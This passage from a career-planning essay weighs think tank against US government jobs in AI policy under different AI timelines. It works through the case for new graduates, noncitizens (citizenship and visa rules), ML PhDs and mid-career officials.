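Finally, the comparison counts anyone who isn't hired as zero, although most people would apply for something else. It also has no negative scores, so it ignores any harm a person might do. 80,000 Hours lists several ways an official could do harm, such as tying AI safety to one political camp, which would make it easier for opponents to dismiss. Someone who rushes into an influential job because time seems short may be more likely to make that kind of mistake.

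### Whether short timelines favor people with expertise

If only two years are left, someone who already has the necessary knowledge can use most of them. Suppose an expert and a newcomer both start at a think tank after six months, but the newcomer needs another year to become useful. The expert then has a year and a half of useful work, and the newcomer has six months. With ten years left, they would have nine and a half years and eight and a half, a difference of about a tenth. On this argument, short timelines are a reason for experienced people to move into AI policy now and for beginners to expect less influence.

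The COVID-19 pandemic is the usual example. *The US AI policy landscape* says that long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. But *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* says the people who mattered most in March 2020 weren't necessarily the epidemiologists with the best credentials. Some had spent years preparing plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

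The essay also claims that many people have gone from knowing very little to being a top expert in a narrow part of AI policy within 12 months. Much of the field is so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a determined person can read nearly everything on some topics in a few months. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* similarly reports that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. Both accounts are based on observed successes, so they show that a fast start is possible, not that it is likely.

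These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate knowledge of AI policy, which may take months to acquire, from professional judgment and a network, which take much longer. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reports that several people consulted for it thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, while the judgment and outside relationships that senior jobs require take years or decades. Short timelines would then favor an experienced negotiator who knows little about AI over a graduate who knows the research well.

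Experienced people don't necessarily find the move easy, though. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* describes 13 people who called entering AI safety their most complicated career change. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as policy, law and technology. That experience may help them become useful sooner without helping them get hired sooner.

### A US citizen just out of college

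A new graduate has the widest choice of employers but would have the least influence at any of them. *The US AI policy landscape* estimates that a strong performer in Congress can rise from intern to an influential policy job in two to three years. If H is 2, the main decisions will be over at about the time the graduate could start to influence them. The graduate may as well take the first relevant job available, since waiting six months for a better one would use up a quarter of those two years.

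With H at 5, Congress looks better than a think tank for graduates who can tolerate the hours and are willing to pick a party. Many staff jobs require only a bachelor's degree. The guide also says that three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper practical knowledge of politics than three years at a think tank. The table may understate the value of starting in Congress, because it assumes that promotion never makes a year in government more valuable. But a graduate who gets only a think tank offer shouldn't turn it down to wait for Congress, because many junior congressional staffers started at think tanks.

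A bad first job does little harm to someone with ten years available. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* recommends that undergraduates put exploration and career capital ahead of direct impact. *The US AI policy landscape* gives largely the same advice and warns beginners against taking only jobs with AI in the title. It recommends that they focus on AI sooner if they expect the key decisions within three to five years. Even then, it describes some general preparation as worthwhile for anyone who isn't confident that human-level AI will arrive by 2027.

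### A noncitizen

Two sets of rules keep most noncitizens out of federal jobs. The first covers the competitive service, which includes most of the civil service. Under Executive Order 11935, agencies can appoint only US citizens and nationals to these jobs, according to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply?*. Nationals who aren't citizens include people born in American Samoa. An agency may occasionally hire someone else when no qualified citizen is available. The US Department of Commerce's *HR Bulletin FY07 071* (2023) adds that OPM can approve exceptions in specific cases or for temporary appointments.

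The second set of rules is about pay, and it also covers the excepted service, the jobs that agencies fill outside the usual competitive process. The Library of Congress explains that the government generally can't use money appropriated by Congress to pay noncitizen employees. The exceptions include green card holders seeking citizenship, and some refugees and people with asylum. The US House of Representatives applies similar conditions to paid jobs in its offices in the continental United States.

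"Seeking citizenship" is defined fairly broadly, and a court can hire someone who isn't yet eligible to apply for it. Permanent residents become eligible after five years, or three if they are married to a citizen. US Courts' *Citizenship Requirements Employment Judiciary* says that they must apply within six months of becoming eligible and normally finish within two years.

| Status | Competitive service | Excepted service | Paid House job | Think tank |
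|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident seeking citizenship | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary visa | Rarely | Rarely | Generally no | Yes, with permission to work |

Permanent residents who are eligible for agency jobs may still not be competitive for them. Harvard Law School's *International Student Guide* warns that agencies will prefer a citizen unless the permanent resident has a skill that is hard to find. Many national security jobs are also closed to noncitizens because they require a security clearance.

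For someone on a temporary visa, pG is close to zero, so a think tank job beats direct entry into the US government at any horizon, however little a think tank year is worth. The job's value has to come from being a substitute for government work, because q is also close to zero. Even a researcher who got a green card today would normally have to wait five years to apply for citizenship, and perhaps another year for a decision, which is too late if H is 5 and leaves about four years if H is 10.

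For many noncitizens, it is more useful to compare the think tank job with a job in their own government. With H at 5 and w at 0.5, the think tank job is worth 2.25 years in the US government. Four years in the home government would match that if each were worth at least 56% of a year in the US government. A British researcher who could join the AI Security Institute might well think each year there is worth that much, while someone whose government has little influence over AI companies or chips might not.

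Visa rules also affect the choice for applicants who need sponsorship to work in the US. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the annual cap on the H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, so a think tank may be able to avoid the lottery that companies face. But the visa ties the worker to one employer, and a researcher whose grant ends may have about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Before moving, an applicant should ask how long the funding lasts.

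### A machine learning PhD

Governments and think tanks both have reason to want people who understand AI systems and can explain them. TechCongress (2025) says congressional offices, agencies and think tanks rely on specialists who can explain technical ideas in plain language. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds some evidence of a need for people who combine technical and policy skills, though it says information on policy jobs is scarce. 80,000 Hours thinks technical expertise matters more at think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs.

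A US citizen with this background has a good chance at either a think tank or an agency, so the choice may depend on how long the government job takes to start. If technical research makes a think tank year worth 0.75 of a government year, then with H at 5 the think tank job is worth about 3.4 government years, and it is the better choice if the government job would take more than about 1.6 years to start. With H at 2, it is the better choice if the wait is longer than about ten and a half months. A technical team with a hiring freeze could easily take that long to hire someone, but an agency with direct-hire authority and an open vacancy might be faster.

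*The US AI policy landscape* generally advises against a PhD for a policy career, because it can take six years or more and usually has limited benefit outside academia and some technical fields. If H is 5, the decisions come before graduation. If H is 10, six years of study and a one-year wait leave three years in government, compared with nine for someone who applied immediately, so each of those three years would have to be worth three times as much to make up for the delay. The guide makes exceptions for people who have already started, for shorter British doctorates, and for research-heavy jobs or agency posts where the degree is an advantage.

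### A mid-career official

An official who already works on AI doesn't have to wait or go through a hiring process. If H is 2, staying is worth 2, and leaving for a think tank is worth at most 0.75. Todd similarly says that a senior official and a recent graduate have very different amounts of influence, so they shouldn't plan around the same timeline.

Officials in unrelated offices should probably try to transfer before they consider leaving government. If H is 2, a transfer that took six months would leave a year and a half of AI work in government, which is worth twice as much as the same time at a think tank if w is 0.5. They would have to learn about AI, but they already know how to get a decision through an agency, which seems to take longer to learn. A year at a think tank makes more sense for an official whose agency has no AI work to transfer to, or whose office has closed.

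Political appointees have less control over when they can return. A Democrat who left office in January 2025 can't expect another appointment before January 2029, more than two years from now, and even that depends on the next presidential election. If H is 2, direct entry is worth nothing to this person, and a think tank is the better choice by default. If H is 5, they could spend two or three years in office after the election, and working at a think tank until then wouldn't reduce that time.
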